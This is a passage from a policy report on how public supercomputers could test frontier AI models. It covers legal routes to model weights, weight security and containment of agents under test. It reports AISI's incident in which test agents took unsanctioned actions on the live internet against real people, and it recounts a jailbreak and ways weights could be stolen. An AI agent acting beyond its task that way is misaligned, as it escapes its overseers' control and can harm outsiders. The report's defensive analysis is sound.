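The focus on cyberattacks also leaves out much of the DOE laboratories' main expertise. A model that could help someone make a pathogen or a nuclear weapon but was mediocre at hacking might never count as a covered model. CAISI's agreements are broader, so they remain the more useful way to obtain models to test for those dangers.

### The unpublished framework

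A White House official said on 3 August that the agencies had completed the framework on time. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The companies invited to a meeting about the final version agreed to it, according to Fortune (2026). However, the White House did not plan to publish it, and many smaller developers had not seen it.

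Even the companies at the meeting may not have a copy. Axios's September *Scoop* (2026) reported that officials did not let them scan or photograph the document, so they are largely relying on memory. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under freedom of information law and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

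Outsiders therefore know about the framework mostly from people who attended the briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published in August, cites several who said that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Officials from several agencies would carry out the review, and would prefer to test a version close to the planned release. This makes it less likely that the public gets a different model from the one the government tested, but leaves the developer less time to fix serious problems.

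The same people said that the models would be "stored in high-security environments", with limits on which employees could use them and detailed logs of who did. This is the strongest public sign that the government expects to hold copies of the weights, since an agency that only queries a developer's servers has no model to store. The evidence is still thin, because Axios did not report whose environments these would be, and a developer might be able to meet the requirement by securing the model in its own data centre.

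If the government holds copies of frontier models, a DOE supercomputer would be an obvious place to keep them, but so would a classified cloud or one of the NSA's machines.

Open-weight models are outside the framework. A public laboratory can download one after its release, but so can everyone else, and the developer cannot recall the copies if the model turns out to be dangerous. Testing before release therefore matters at least as much for these models as for others. The main ways to arrange it are to use CAISI's agreements or to approach the developer directly.

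A developer that declines to take part in the framework faces no penalty under the order. The Congressional Research Service says the system could fail if a major developer refuses to take part, if the criteria for which models count are narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

### The June export controls

Events in June 2026 made some observers doubt that the system was really voluntary. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic received a letter telling it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department.

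The department was using its power to control exports, which can cover foreigners inside the US as well as abroad. The letter applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company switched off both models for every customer.

According to Anthropic, the letter did not explain the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5, which amounted to asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had uncovered a few minor, already known weaknesses that other companies' models could find without a jailbreak. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

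The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Four days earlier, OpenAI had released its GPT-5.6 models to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributed the limited release to pressure from the administration, which had vetted the partners. OpenAI released the models broadly in July, after the administration approved the release.

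*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner for the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to licensing, although none does alone. Conner reasons that a developer cannot treat a request as optional after seeing what happened to Anthropic. He also objects to how much power the system gives the president.

OpenAI's delay supports the argument. The company said publicly that it had planned an open launch but changed the plan at the government's request. Waiting for officials to approve a release is much like waiting for a licence, regardless of the order's wording on permits.

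The Anthropic case is not evidence that a developer will be punished for staying out of the framework. Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and the government acted because of a reported jailbreak, not because the company had refused to share a model. The case may even make cooperation look less worthwhile, since cooperating did not protect Anthropic.

Export controls can stop a company from distributing a model, but they do not entitle the government to a copy for a public laboratory to test. They do give officials bargaining power, because a company that could lose its best product for 18 days has a good reason to offer more access when asked, and perhaps to deliver the weights. But the laboratory would then depend on pressure from the White House, which could also decide what the laboratory tested and published.

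Export controls could also prevent testing abroad. Taken literally, the June letter cut off AISI's British staff from both models. The US could use the same power to stop a company from sending weights to Isambard-AI in Bristol or JUPITER in Germany. The August framework may add limits. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as unknown whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

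### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938; U.S. Senate, 2025) in September 2025. The bill would give the DOE 90 days to set up a programme for evaluating advanced AI systems. It would also legally require developers of those systems to take part, rather than leaving the government to persuade them.

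The secretary of energy could ask a developer for whatever the programme needed, including:

- the model's weights
- its underlying code
- the data used to train it
- the software that implements it
- detailed information about its design and training

This list would solve several problems for a public supercomputer because it covers the developer's private software and training data as well as the weights. Evaluators could search the training data for topics that worried them, which they can't do with a copy of the model alone.

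The secretary could make a request long before a model's release. The bill's definition of a developer includes anyone who takes steps to start training an advanced system for commercial use, so the duty could apply while the model was still in training. It would also cover a model that the company was already using internally before a planned release.

Under the bill, a developer that refused could not release the model, sell it or give anyone outside the company access to it. It would also face a fine of at least $1 million for each day of the violation, with no maximum. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, a full year of minimum fines would be less than 1% of revenue, so the ban on release would probably be the stronger threat.

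The ban depends on whether the developer has cooperated, not on what the tests find. Suppose the DOE found that a model could help an amateur make a nerve agent. The developer would receive a formal report identifying the risk, but if it had taken part and supplied everything requested, the bill would not stop it from releasing the model the next day. Hawley and Blumenthal intended the programme mainly to collect evidence for Congress. The secretary would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system of oversight, which could include licences. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

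The bill would require red-teaming at least as strong as the jailbreaking expected in the real world. It would also require independent third-party assessments where feasible, but these would be classified, so a university or non-profit group could take part without being able to publish. The DOE would presumably use its own computers, but the bill does not require it to. The bill also provides no money for the work and does not specify how to protect the weights.

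After its introduction, S. 2938 went to the Senate Commerce Committee. A year later, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. They have sponsored more than one AI bill, so this may not have been S. 2938. Later that month, News From The States (2026) judged in *‘Dumbfounds us all’* that Congress was unlikely to do much about AI before the November elections. If S. 2938 does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and would have to be reintroduced.

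### Which models the bill would cover

The bill applies to systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers now build leading models with fewer operations than that, although the threshold may have seemed low enough to cover frontier models when the senators wrote it.

The bill would not cover the hypothetical model used earlier to size the tests. Training that model on 20 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^24 operations, about a seventeenth of the threshold. The developer would have to train it on more than 330 trillion tokens before the bill applied.

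This problem already occurs in practice. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, that figure covers reinforcement learning and other later stages of training as well as the first stage.

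The word "most" allows exceptions. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to backslashN that Mythos and Fable could have used more than 10^26 operations without contradicting Kaplan's statement. If they did, the bill would have covered the models that caused the most alarm in 2026 but missed most of the others. This gap in coverage would probably widen as developers learn to get more from the same amount of computing.

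A public laboratory would also have trouble checking whether a model was over the threshold, because developers rarely publish how much computing they used. The secretary could demand records from a developer whose model was covered, but a developer that claimed to be under the threshold could argue that it didn't have to provide them. The bill has no procedure for settling such a dispute.

The secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a law approving it. That might take longer than a generation of models lasts. Hawley and Blumenthal anticipated the general problem, since the permanent system they asked for would have to account for more efficient training.

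One alternative is to lower the threshold to 10^25. This would cover more models, but it would still miss the invented one and would add older, weaker models that need less attention. Another is to test what a model can do, as the executive order does with its classified hacking tests. This measures danger more directly, but the government needs access to the model before it can decide whether it is entitled to access. A law could deal with that by requiring a short test of every new model from a large developer, and letting the government demand the weights only of models that did well on dangerous tasks.

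Kaplan discusses a third measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested that companies use it to set limits on their own progress. Pretraining loss reflects better training methods as well as more computing, but it leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning, which gives models much of their skill at writing code. A model could therefore become much better at hacking with no change in its pretraining loss.

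### Earlier and later bills

Before S. 2938, Congress had considered the TEST AI Act of 2023, which would have told NIST and the DOE to set up AI testbeds together, including classified ones where necessary. Sen. Luján's office argued in *Testing and Evaluation Systems for Trusted Artificial Intelligence (TEST AI) Act* that the DOE was the only federal agency with the computing and data needed to build and test advanced AI.

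The more ambitious *Department of Energy AI Act*, introduced in the U.S. Congress in 2024, also failed to become law. It would have authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years, set up at least eight AI research centres at national laboratories, and created a programme to evaluate risks such as AI models helping with nuclear weapons or deceiving their human operators.

The TEST AI Act would not have helped much with obtaining a proprietary model because it was about building places to test, and neither would the 2024 bill, which relied on partnerships with companies. S. 2938 would compel developers to hand over models but provides no money for the computers and staff to test them. A law that both compelled access and funded testing would suit public supercomputers better than any of the three bills alone.

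More recent proposals focus on stopping dangerous releases. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released principles that include a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). A power to block releases would give developers a strong reason to cooperate with tests, and it would fill the gap in S. 2938 for models that do badly on them.

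### The EU's AI Act and code of practice

The EU can already compel developers to provide access to their models. Article 92 of the AI Act allows the Commission, through its AI Office, to evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's documents are not enough to show whether the company has followed the law, or to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. A warning from the Commission's panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation of such a risk.

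The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work. It can request access to the model through an interface or other suitable technical means, including source code, but must give its reasons and set a deadline. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, about four times the total of a year's minimum fines under S. 2938.

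Article 92 does not mention weights. The Commission could argue that "other means" include a copy of them, particularly if it needed to fine-tune the model and the developer's interface did not allow this. The developer would probably answer that the Commission could get the same results with less risk on the developer's own servers. Until this question is settled, a European supercomputer centre cannot count on receiving the weights.

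The power is also better suited to investigations than to routine testing before release, because the developer does not have to submit each new model and wait for the Commission's approval. But the law covers more models than S. 2938 would. It presumes that a model poses systemic risks if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American bill's threshold, and the Commission can designate models below that line. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can order the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market.

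The code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, covers routine testing. Developers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that has not signed must show that it complies in some other way.

Under the code, developers of the riskiest models agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate them. The main exceptions are when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or when the developer has looked for suitable evaluators and found none. Evaluators should get "appropriate" access, which may extend to activations, gradients and versions with few safeguards, but the developer is the first to judge what is appropriate.

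The code lets developers give outside researchers access after release in several ways, including through an interface, on the company's premises or on hardware the company supplies. A developer can meet its commitments through any of these without sending weights to a public supercomputer. An evaluator in Europe could ask to use JUPITER, but would have to persuade both the developer and JUPITER's operator.

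### Which routes reach the weights

The next table compares the routes for a proprietary model. The hosting contract is the kind of agreement that OpenAI made with Los Alamos.

| Route | Who can ask | What the developer provides | When | If the developer refuses | Does it reach the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting contract | The laboratory or its parent agency | A copy of the model, with agreed uses | As agreed | No penalty | Yes, once so far |
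| CAISI agreement | CAISI | Access, often with safeguards reduced | Before and after release | No stated penalty | Not stated; possible for classified tests |
| AISI's arrangements | AISI | Access, as agreed | Often before release | No legal penalty | No known case |
| Executive Order 14409 | Agencies chosen under the order | Access to a covered model | Up to 30 days before release to partners | No penalty in the order, but possible pressure | Perhaps, if the government stores copies |
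| S. 2938 (not law) | Secretary of energy | Weights, code, data and software | On request, possibly during training | Ban on release and at least $1 million a day | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | European Commission | An interface or other means, including source code | During an investigation | Fine of up to 3% of turnover | Not expressly |
| EU code of practice | Evaluators the developer accepts | "Appropriate" access | Mainly before release | Developer must show compliance another way | Not required |

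CAISI's and AISI's existing arrangements are usually enough for tests that need only an interface, and a public laboratory could contribute experts or practice networks without asking for the model. To do full fine-tuning or interpretability research on its own machine, a laboratory would currently have to negotiate a hosting contract, as Los Alamos did, and include in it the right to test the model.

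## Protecting the weights and containing the model

A developer that sends a model to a public supercomputer risks having the weights stolen, and the host risks an AI agent under test doing damage outside the machine. An ordinary research supercomputer is not secure enough for the newest proprietary models. A sealed-off part of one could be, but the strongest protections rule out some tests or exclude most outside evaluators.

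### What a theft would cost

RAND (2024), a US research organisation, drew on interviews with more than 30 experts to explain why thieves would want a model's weights above all. The weights hold the result of all the data, computing and research that went into training. To use them, a thief needs only some chips and the model's design, which the weights may reveal. Training the hypothetical trillion-parameter model used earlier would take more than 4 million GPU-hours, but a thief could run it on 16 chips.

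RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. A competitor that stole a model would also save the cost of the failed experiments that came before it.

A theft could harm the public too. A thief would have the model without the developer's filters and account checks, and could fine-tune away its refusals, and nobody could recall the stolen copy. The developer's home country would also lose some of its lead over rivals. That would matter to a government that treats access to some models as a national security issue, as the US did in June 2026.

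The loss from a theft shrinks as a model ages. In AISI's cyberattack tests, open-weight models caught up with proprietary ones within months, so stealing a year-old model might gain a thief little beyond what anyone could download. Pre-deployment testing is the hardest case because the weights have to move when they are most valuable.

### Who might try

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) names state-backed groups and competitors as the main suspects in the theft of a model. It adds criminals and insiders as suspects in related crimes, such as stealing the knowledge needed to build a similar model. The paper, written for the British security think tank RUSI, had Google's support and drew on 39 experts.

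Hurel and colleagues also rate how much each kind of access adds to each risk. They give access to the machines that run a model a medium rating for theft, but a high one for stolen passwords and for access that continues after it should have ended. Intruders at that level are the hardest to detect and remove. The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative.

Approved users can also leak a model. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to selected outside researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues blame the leak on human error, technical error and weak protection. A supercomputer centre that let evaluators download weights to their own computers would risk the same kind of leak.

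Hosting also gives thieves a second target. RAND warns that strong security at one site does not help if a less secure copy exists elsewhere. If the yearly chance of theft is *p* at the developer and *q* at the supercomputer centre, and the two are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). With invented figures of 2% for *p* and 5% for *q*, hosting raises the chance from 2% to 6.9%. If the centre deletes its copy after a month, the chance is about 2.4%.

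Deleting the weights early is one of the cheapest protections, but it stops evaluators from retesting the model. As a compromise, the centre could keep an encrypted copy while the developer held the key, although the developer could then refuse a retest.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, including guessing passwords, bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. Protection against one kind of attack does little against another, so a data centre with excellent software security is still vulnerable to a corrupt employee. RAND therefore describes five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each with a broad set of measures that includes everything in the levels below.

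| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Multifactor login, access controls, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Guarded data centres, records of every copy of the weights, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups and insiders | Dedicated devices for the weights, software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of security |
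| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Encryption while the model runs, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence, eight independent layers |

RAND offers the levels as benchmarks, not a formal standard. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top of the scale. Some thought SL3's measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

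In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Work towards it has since begun. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first version of a standard for AI data centres, and IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a US national effort to reach that level.

Developers seldom rate themselves on this scale. In *Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4, but stressed that no company had said so publicly. Anthropic uses its own scale. Its ASL-3 protections, switched on in May 2025, aim to stop criminals and most insiders but not the most sophisticated state attackers, which is roughly the aim of SL3. Google DeepMind's safety framework refers to RAND's levels and recommends higher ones for models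 with more dangerous abilities.

No government appears to have publicly rated its supercomputers on this scale. A classified network would meet some SL5 requirements, including isolation, but an open research machine would fall far short.

The levels may also need updating as attackers improve. RAND based its measures on what each kind of attacker could do in 2024, and IFP warns that AI models will increasingly help attackers with few resources. A centre that could keep out a criminal gang in 2024 may now need stronger protection to do so.

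### A shared research machine against the scale

Isambard-AI shows how far an open research supercomputer is from SL3. The University of Bristol's *How we built the UK's sovereign AI supercomputing stack* reports that thousands of people, including start-up staff as well as academics, have used the national pool that Isambard-AI belongs to. Once a project is approved, software creates its accounts and storage within seconds.

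This openness is good for science but makes the machine harder to secure. Every user can already run programs on it, which an outside attacker would have to break in to do. File permissions keep users out of one another's data, but administrators can bypass them, and so can anyone who gains administrator rights through a software flaw. The nodes also share storage. SL3 requires dedicated devices for the weights, and software that lets authorised people use a model without being able to copy it. An open machine probably meets many of SL2's requirements but few of those that SL3 adds.

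After break-ins at European supercomputing centres in May 2020, the operators of ARCHER, then Britain's national supercomputer, took it offline. Centres in Germany and Switzerland also took systems offline, including Jülich, which now runs JUPITER. The security team of EGI, a federation of European research computing centres, reported that the attackers were moving between sites with stolen login credentials. Researchers often have accounts at several centres, so credentials stolen at one university can give access to machines in other countries. In some cases the attackers used the computers to mine cryptocurrency.

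Those attackers seem to have wanted computing time more than data, so the episode is weak evidence of how well a centre would resist spies looking for a particular file. But someone who can log in to mine cryptocurrency can also look for files to copy. Centres have tightened their logins since then. Isambard-AI's team built its own system for issuing login certificates, which, unlike traditional keys, can expire without anyone cancelling them. Expiry makes stolen credentials less useful, but it does not stop a dishonest user or administrator.

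NIST published guidance on securing supercomputers, SP 800-223, in February 2024. It divides a supercomputer into four zones: the login machines that connect to the outside world, the management servers that control the system, the nodes that do the computing, and the storage. An operator can protect each zone according to its risks. For example, administrators can reach the management servers through a separate network that ordinary users cannot see, and can clear a node's memory before the next job starts. According to the guidance, security software can also slow down the machine's calculations.

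In 2025 NIST issued a draft follow-up, SP 800-234, which adapts the US government's standard security controls to supercomputers. It starts from the "moderate" set, one step below the strictest. RAND's SL4 calls for compliance with FedRAMP High, a cloud security standard built on the strictest set. A centre could therefore follow the supercomputer guidance carefully and still be unready to protect a model that state hackers want to steal.

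### A dedicated partition

The simplest remedy is for the operator to set aside some nodes, give them their own storage and login server, and block traffic between them and other users. A few named administrators manage this partition.

The operator would lose little capacity, because even full fine-tuning of the hypothetical model would take only about 3% of Isambard-AI. A smaller cluster, such as Argonne's Minerva, could be easier to separate.

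Evaluators on the partition can run any test that works on a copy of the weights, including interpretability research and fine-tuning. The partition excludes only people who fail a background check or whom the developer rejects. But its administrators can still read the weights, and so can evaluators unless the operator adds software to prevent it. A service like the National Deep Inference Fabric, with strict limits on what researchers can request, would make a leak like LLaMA's less likely.

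The operator can also limit how fast data leaves the partition. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits would stop theft with little harm to legitimate work, while others thought they would harm that work without stopping theft.

For the invented model, whether a connection slow enough to prevent theft would also hinder research depends on the test. Sixteen chips produce about 10,000 tokens a second, or roughly 40 kilobytes of text. A connection limited to that speed could carry all of an agent campaign's results, but a thief would need about 290 days to copy 1,000 gigabytes of weights through it. Interpretability research can produce far more data. The activations of one layer for 1 billion tokens take up 33 terabytes, 33 times as much as the weights, so a limit that stops theft would also stop researchers from exporting them. Researchers would have to analyse the activations inside the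 partition and export only small results, such as a trained probe.

A partition with these additions might approach SL3. That could be enough for an already released model that open-weight models have nearly matched. The developer of a new model would probably also want protection from the host's own administrators.

### Encryption while the model runs

Operators routinely encrypt files on disk and in transit between computers. But a chip normally has to decrypt the weights to use them, and an administrator could then copy them from the chip's memory. Confidential computing uses hardware to prevent this. The main processor encrypts the memory of a protected program, the connection to the GPU carries only encrypted data, and the GPU blocks outside attempts to read its memory.

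The developer also needs proof that the protection is switched on, which it gets through a check called attestation. As the computer starts, the hardware makes a digital fingerprint of each layer of software and signs the fingerprints with a key built into the chip. The developer compares these fingerprints with the ones it expects and sends the key that decrypts the weights only if they match.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed in 2024 that confidential computing was the right next step for protecting weights, though it was not yet ready for everyday use. Speed is no longer a serious objection. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) put the slowdown for ordinary inference at about 5% to 7%. They work for Tinfoil, which sells this kind of protection, but they also report less favorable results for interpretability research.

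Those results come from Pour Demain, a policy group in Brussels. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) looked for secure ways to let outsiders study a model's internals, and Tlaie later tried one at Pour Demain. The test used GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight Nvidia H200 chips. Tlaie recorded activations with vllm-lens, a free tool from AISI. Encryption made this 33% slower.

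The slowdown came mostly from how vllm-lens runs the model. Normally the GPU replays a long recorded sequence of instructions for each token. To copy out activations, vllm-lens has to turn the recordings off, so the CPU sends the instructions one at a time. Each instruction has to cross the encrypted connection, and the delays add up.

Turning off the recordings slows the work far more than encryption does. In another set of timings, a task that took 0.445 seconds in normal use took 1.567 seconds with vllm-lens, about three and a half times as long. Encryption raised that to 2.168 seconds, another 38%. An evaluator with enough computing time for interpretability research on a large model can therefore probably do it under encryption. McCann-Sayles and Verma expect that a better version of the tool could keep the recordings for layers the researcher is not studying.

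The hypothetical model's size is a bigger problem. A computer with eight H200s has about 1,128 gigabytes of memory, so the model would fit with 128 gigabytes to spare, enough for six transcripts of 100,000 tokens at once. That is adequate for a question set, but a large agent campaign would be slow. Full fine-tuning would need more than 20 such computers working together, and the network traffic between them would also need protection.

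Many public machines may also lack the hardware for confidential computing, which needs support from the main processor as well as the GPU. Isambard-AI's Arm processors appear to belong to a generation without that support. A white paper from Anthropic describes two ways to protect a model on AI chips: the protection can be built into the chip, or a protected area of the main processor can act as a bridge to the chip. Neither is easy to add to a supercomputer that a government has already bought.

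Where the hardware is available, encryption in use allows the same tests as a partition, except for the largest training jobs. Evaluators can work inside the protected program as usual, so this method excludes few of them, but it protects the weights only from the host and not from the evaluators.

### A secure enclave that neither side can look into

A secure enclave is an area of a computer protected by confidential computing. The developer and the evaluator can agree in advance on a program to run inside it. The developer supplies the weights, the evaluator supplies the questions, and only the agreed results come out. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne pointed out in 2025 that this protects the evaluator as well as the developer, which most other arrangements do badly.

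AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, tried this in 2024. The enclave ran on a single type of Nvidia chip, the H100, in Microsoft's cloud. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe the procedure:

1. Each side uploaded its real material to its own server, along with an invented version that the other side could see.
2. A researcher used the invented versions to write and try out the test program.
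3. Both organisations read the program, checked the enclave and signed their approval.
4. The real model and questions travelled to the enclave in encrypted form, and the program ran.
5. The researcher received the results, and the enclave erased everything else and shut down.

Anthropic could not see AISI's biology questions, and AISI could not see Anthropic's weights. But Beers and Toner (2025) note in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that Anthropic could read AISI's test program, and Trask and colleagues add that the researcher could see the model's full design. Neither side risked exposing real secrets, because the model was GPT-2, which OpenAI published in 2019, and the questions were five rows from a public dataset.

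According to Beers and Toner, the test took under two hours once the model and the data were in the enclave. Trask and colleagues, who ran it, report a much shorter total of 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on a call. That included writing and approving the program, as well as the 1 minute and 11 seconds it took to move the files, run the test and return the results.

The approval took almost 27 minutes, which is acceptable for one large question set. But interpretability researchers often choose each experiment after seeing the results of the last. If they needed 200 approvals, the two organisations would spend about 90 hours in meetings. Charnock and colleagues also point out that everyone has to be online at the same time.

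A frontier model would be harder to test securely because it would need several enclaves, and the timing of messages between their chips could reveal something about its design. Nobody in the trial had worked out how to schedule big jobs across many enclaves, or how to hide the model's design from the researcher. Trask and colleagues, who include staff of all three organisations, list the timing leaks as a subject that still needs research, so Beers and Toner look optimistic in thinking that the basic research is done and only engineering remains.

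In August 2026 Google DeepMind had a proprietary model tested in this way. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the non-profit AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute each tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished prompts. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the prompts. This time the weights and prompts were real secrets, but Flash-Lite was one of Google's smaller models and more than a year old.

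The enclave was in Google's own cloud. The encryption is supposed to work no matter who owns the computer, but researchers have broken into earlier enclaves by disturbing the hardware or measuring signals that leak from it. Such attacks are often easier for someone with physical access to the machine, so an evaluator who is worried about the developer would have good reason to prefer a public laboratory's hardware.

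At present an enclave is best for question sets and other programs that both sides can approve in advance. It is poorly suited to manual red-teaming unless the approved program lets testers type whatever they like. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes a standard interface that would give evaluators activations and similar signals but not the weights, with controls on everything that leaves. This would allow much more interpretability research.

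Evaluators who cannot show the developer their methods cannot use enclaves, nor can small groups without the engineers to set one up. OpenMined is working on a way to keep the evaluator's program private. NIST is working with OpenMined on tests that protect both the evaluator and the developer, and expects the results to inform voluntary standards.

The model's design may remain the weak point. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* explains that, unlike weights, ideas about how to build a model are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and that a short conversation can give some of them away. Engineers who adapt a developer's software to a supercomputer will learn some of these ideas, even if an enclave keeps the model's files encrypted.

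### A disconnected classified network

The strongest protection is to keep the weights on a network with no outside connection, in a guarded building where everyone has a security clearance. Venado at Los Alamos works this way. At SL5, RAND requires complete isolation and rules that stop even authorised staff from carrying large amounts of data out of the room.

Isolating a network does not fully protect it. RAND's list of attacks includes ways into disconnected networks, and its examples of serious breaches include those at Iran's nuclear programme and several US intelligence agencies. The other measures in SL5 still matter, especially those against insiders.

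Technically, evaluators on such a network can do everything a partition allows. They can also use classified questions about weapons, which they could not put to a model on an open machine. But each new version of the model has to be physically delivered, a serious drawback when a developer is still changing the model a week before release. An agent test also needs all its tools and practice targets inside the network.

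The bigger drawback of a classified network is that most university researchers, non-profit staff and foreign nationals lack the clearance to use it, and getting clearance can take longer than the whole period for testing a model. A classified network suits government specialists testing whether a model can help with nuclear or biological weapons. For most other evaluators, a well-protected partition or an enclave is more useful, even though it would be easier for a hostile state to attack.

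### Keeping a tested agent inside

Besides keeping attackers out, a host has to stop the model from acting on the outside world, because tests of hacking ability give the model tools and a difficult goal, often with its safeguards switched off.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports that during routine cyber tests in July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations, across 10 of 122 runs. AISI found no evidence that these actions caused real-world harm, and it stopped the tests within about an hour of the first alert.

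AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, which was common practice, so they did not break out of a sealed environment. AISI noticed the problem only afterwards, through its general security monitoring. It has since decided that evaluators must justify internet access each time, and that monitoring should be able to block an agent's actions as they happen. AISI cautions that these were a few events under unusual conditions, and that it is unclear how far the agents understood that their actions were real.

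A public supercomputer has more reason than most hosts to guard against an agent going beyond its task, because it has fast connections to universities and other laboratories, and hundreds of unrelated projects may depend on the same machine. The host should assume that this could happen and isolate the agent's network in advance, which also makes the weights harder to steal. However, an agent without internet access may do worse than a real attacker would, so evaluators could underestimate it. They can reduce this problem by first copying the software and reference material the agent is likely to need onto the isolated network.

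A supercomputer that holds a model's weights could end up running the agent's tools in the same job as the weights, so the host should keep the two on separate nodes and allow only text to pass between them.

### Judging whether a facility is ready

The checklist below combines RAND's benchmarks, the controls Hurel and colleagues recommend, and the lessons AISI drew from its incident. A centre that hosts only open-weight models can skip the items about theft but still needs those about agents.

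1. **Attacker.** The developer and the host have agreed in writing which attackers the facility must withstand, given how new and how dangerous the model is.
2. **Separation.** No other project can reach the nodes, storage or network that the test uses.
3. **People.** The host can name everyone who could read the weights, has vetted them, and requires two people to approve any copy.
4. **Logins.** Every user has a physical security key, and accounts expire automatically on the last day of the test.
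5. **Encryption.** If the hardware can encrypt the model while it runs, the developer and the evaluator have each checked the attestation for themselves.
6. **Exit speed.** The host has calculated how long it would take to copy the weights through every outgoing connection, and monitoring would notice well before then.
7. **Records.** The logs are on a separate system that the test machine's administrators cannot alter, and the agreement limits who may read the evaluator's prompts.
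8. **Agents.** Tools and weights are on separate nodes, and agents have no internet access unless a named person has justified it for that test.
9. **Live monitoring.** Someone can see what an agent is doing and stop it at any hour, and staff have practised doing so.
10. **Incidents.** The host must report a suspected breach to the developer and the evaluator within a fixed number of hours.
11. **Deletion.** The host knows where every copy is, including backups and fine-tuned versions, and can prove that it has erased them.
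12. **Rehearsal.** An outside team has tried to steal a dummy file as large as the real weights, and evaluators have completed a full test with an open-weight model of similar size.

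## Getting time on the machine

Most operators of public supercomputers award time too slowly for testing a model before its release. The largest US programmes take applications once a year, and the European programmes that answer within days are for companies. An evaluator who has obtained a model and found a secure place for it may still wait months for computing time.

An allocation usually starts with a call for proposals, which states who can apply, how much time is available and which subjects have priority. Applicants describe their project and explain why it needs the machine. Other researchers judge the scientific merit of the proposals, while the centre's engineers check that the software will run. Successful applicants sign a user agreement, receive accounts and must use their hours before the award expires. The time is normally free, but the award does not include money for staff.

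The application system suits scientific projects that last months or years. Few calls for proposals mention testing another organisation's AI model, so evaluators have to work out whether their project qualifies and what they would have to publish.

### The UK's AI Research Resource

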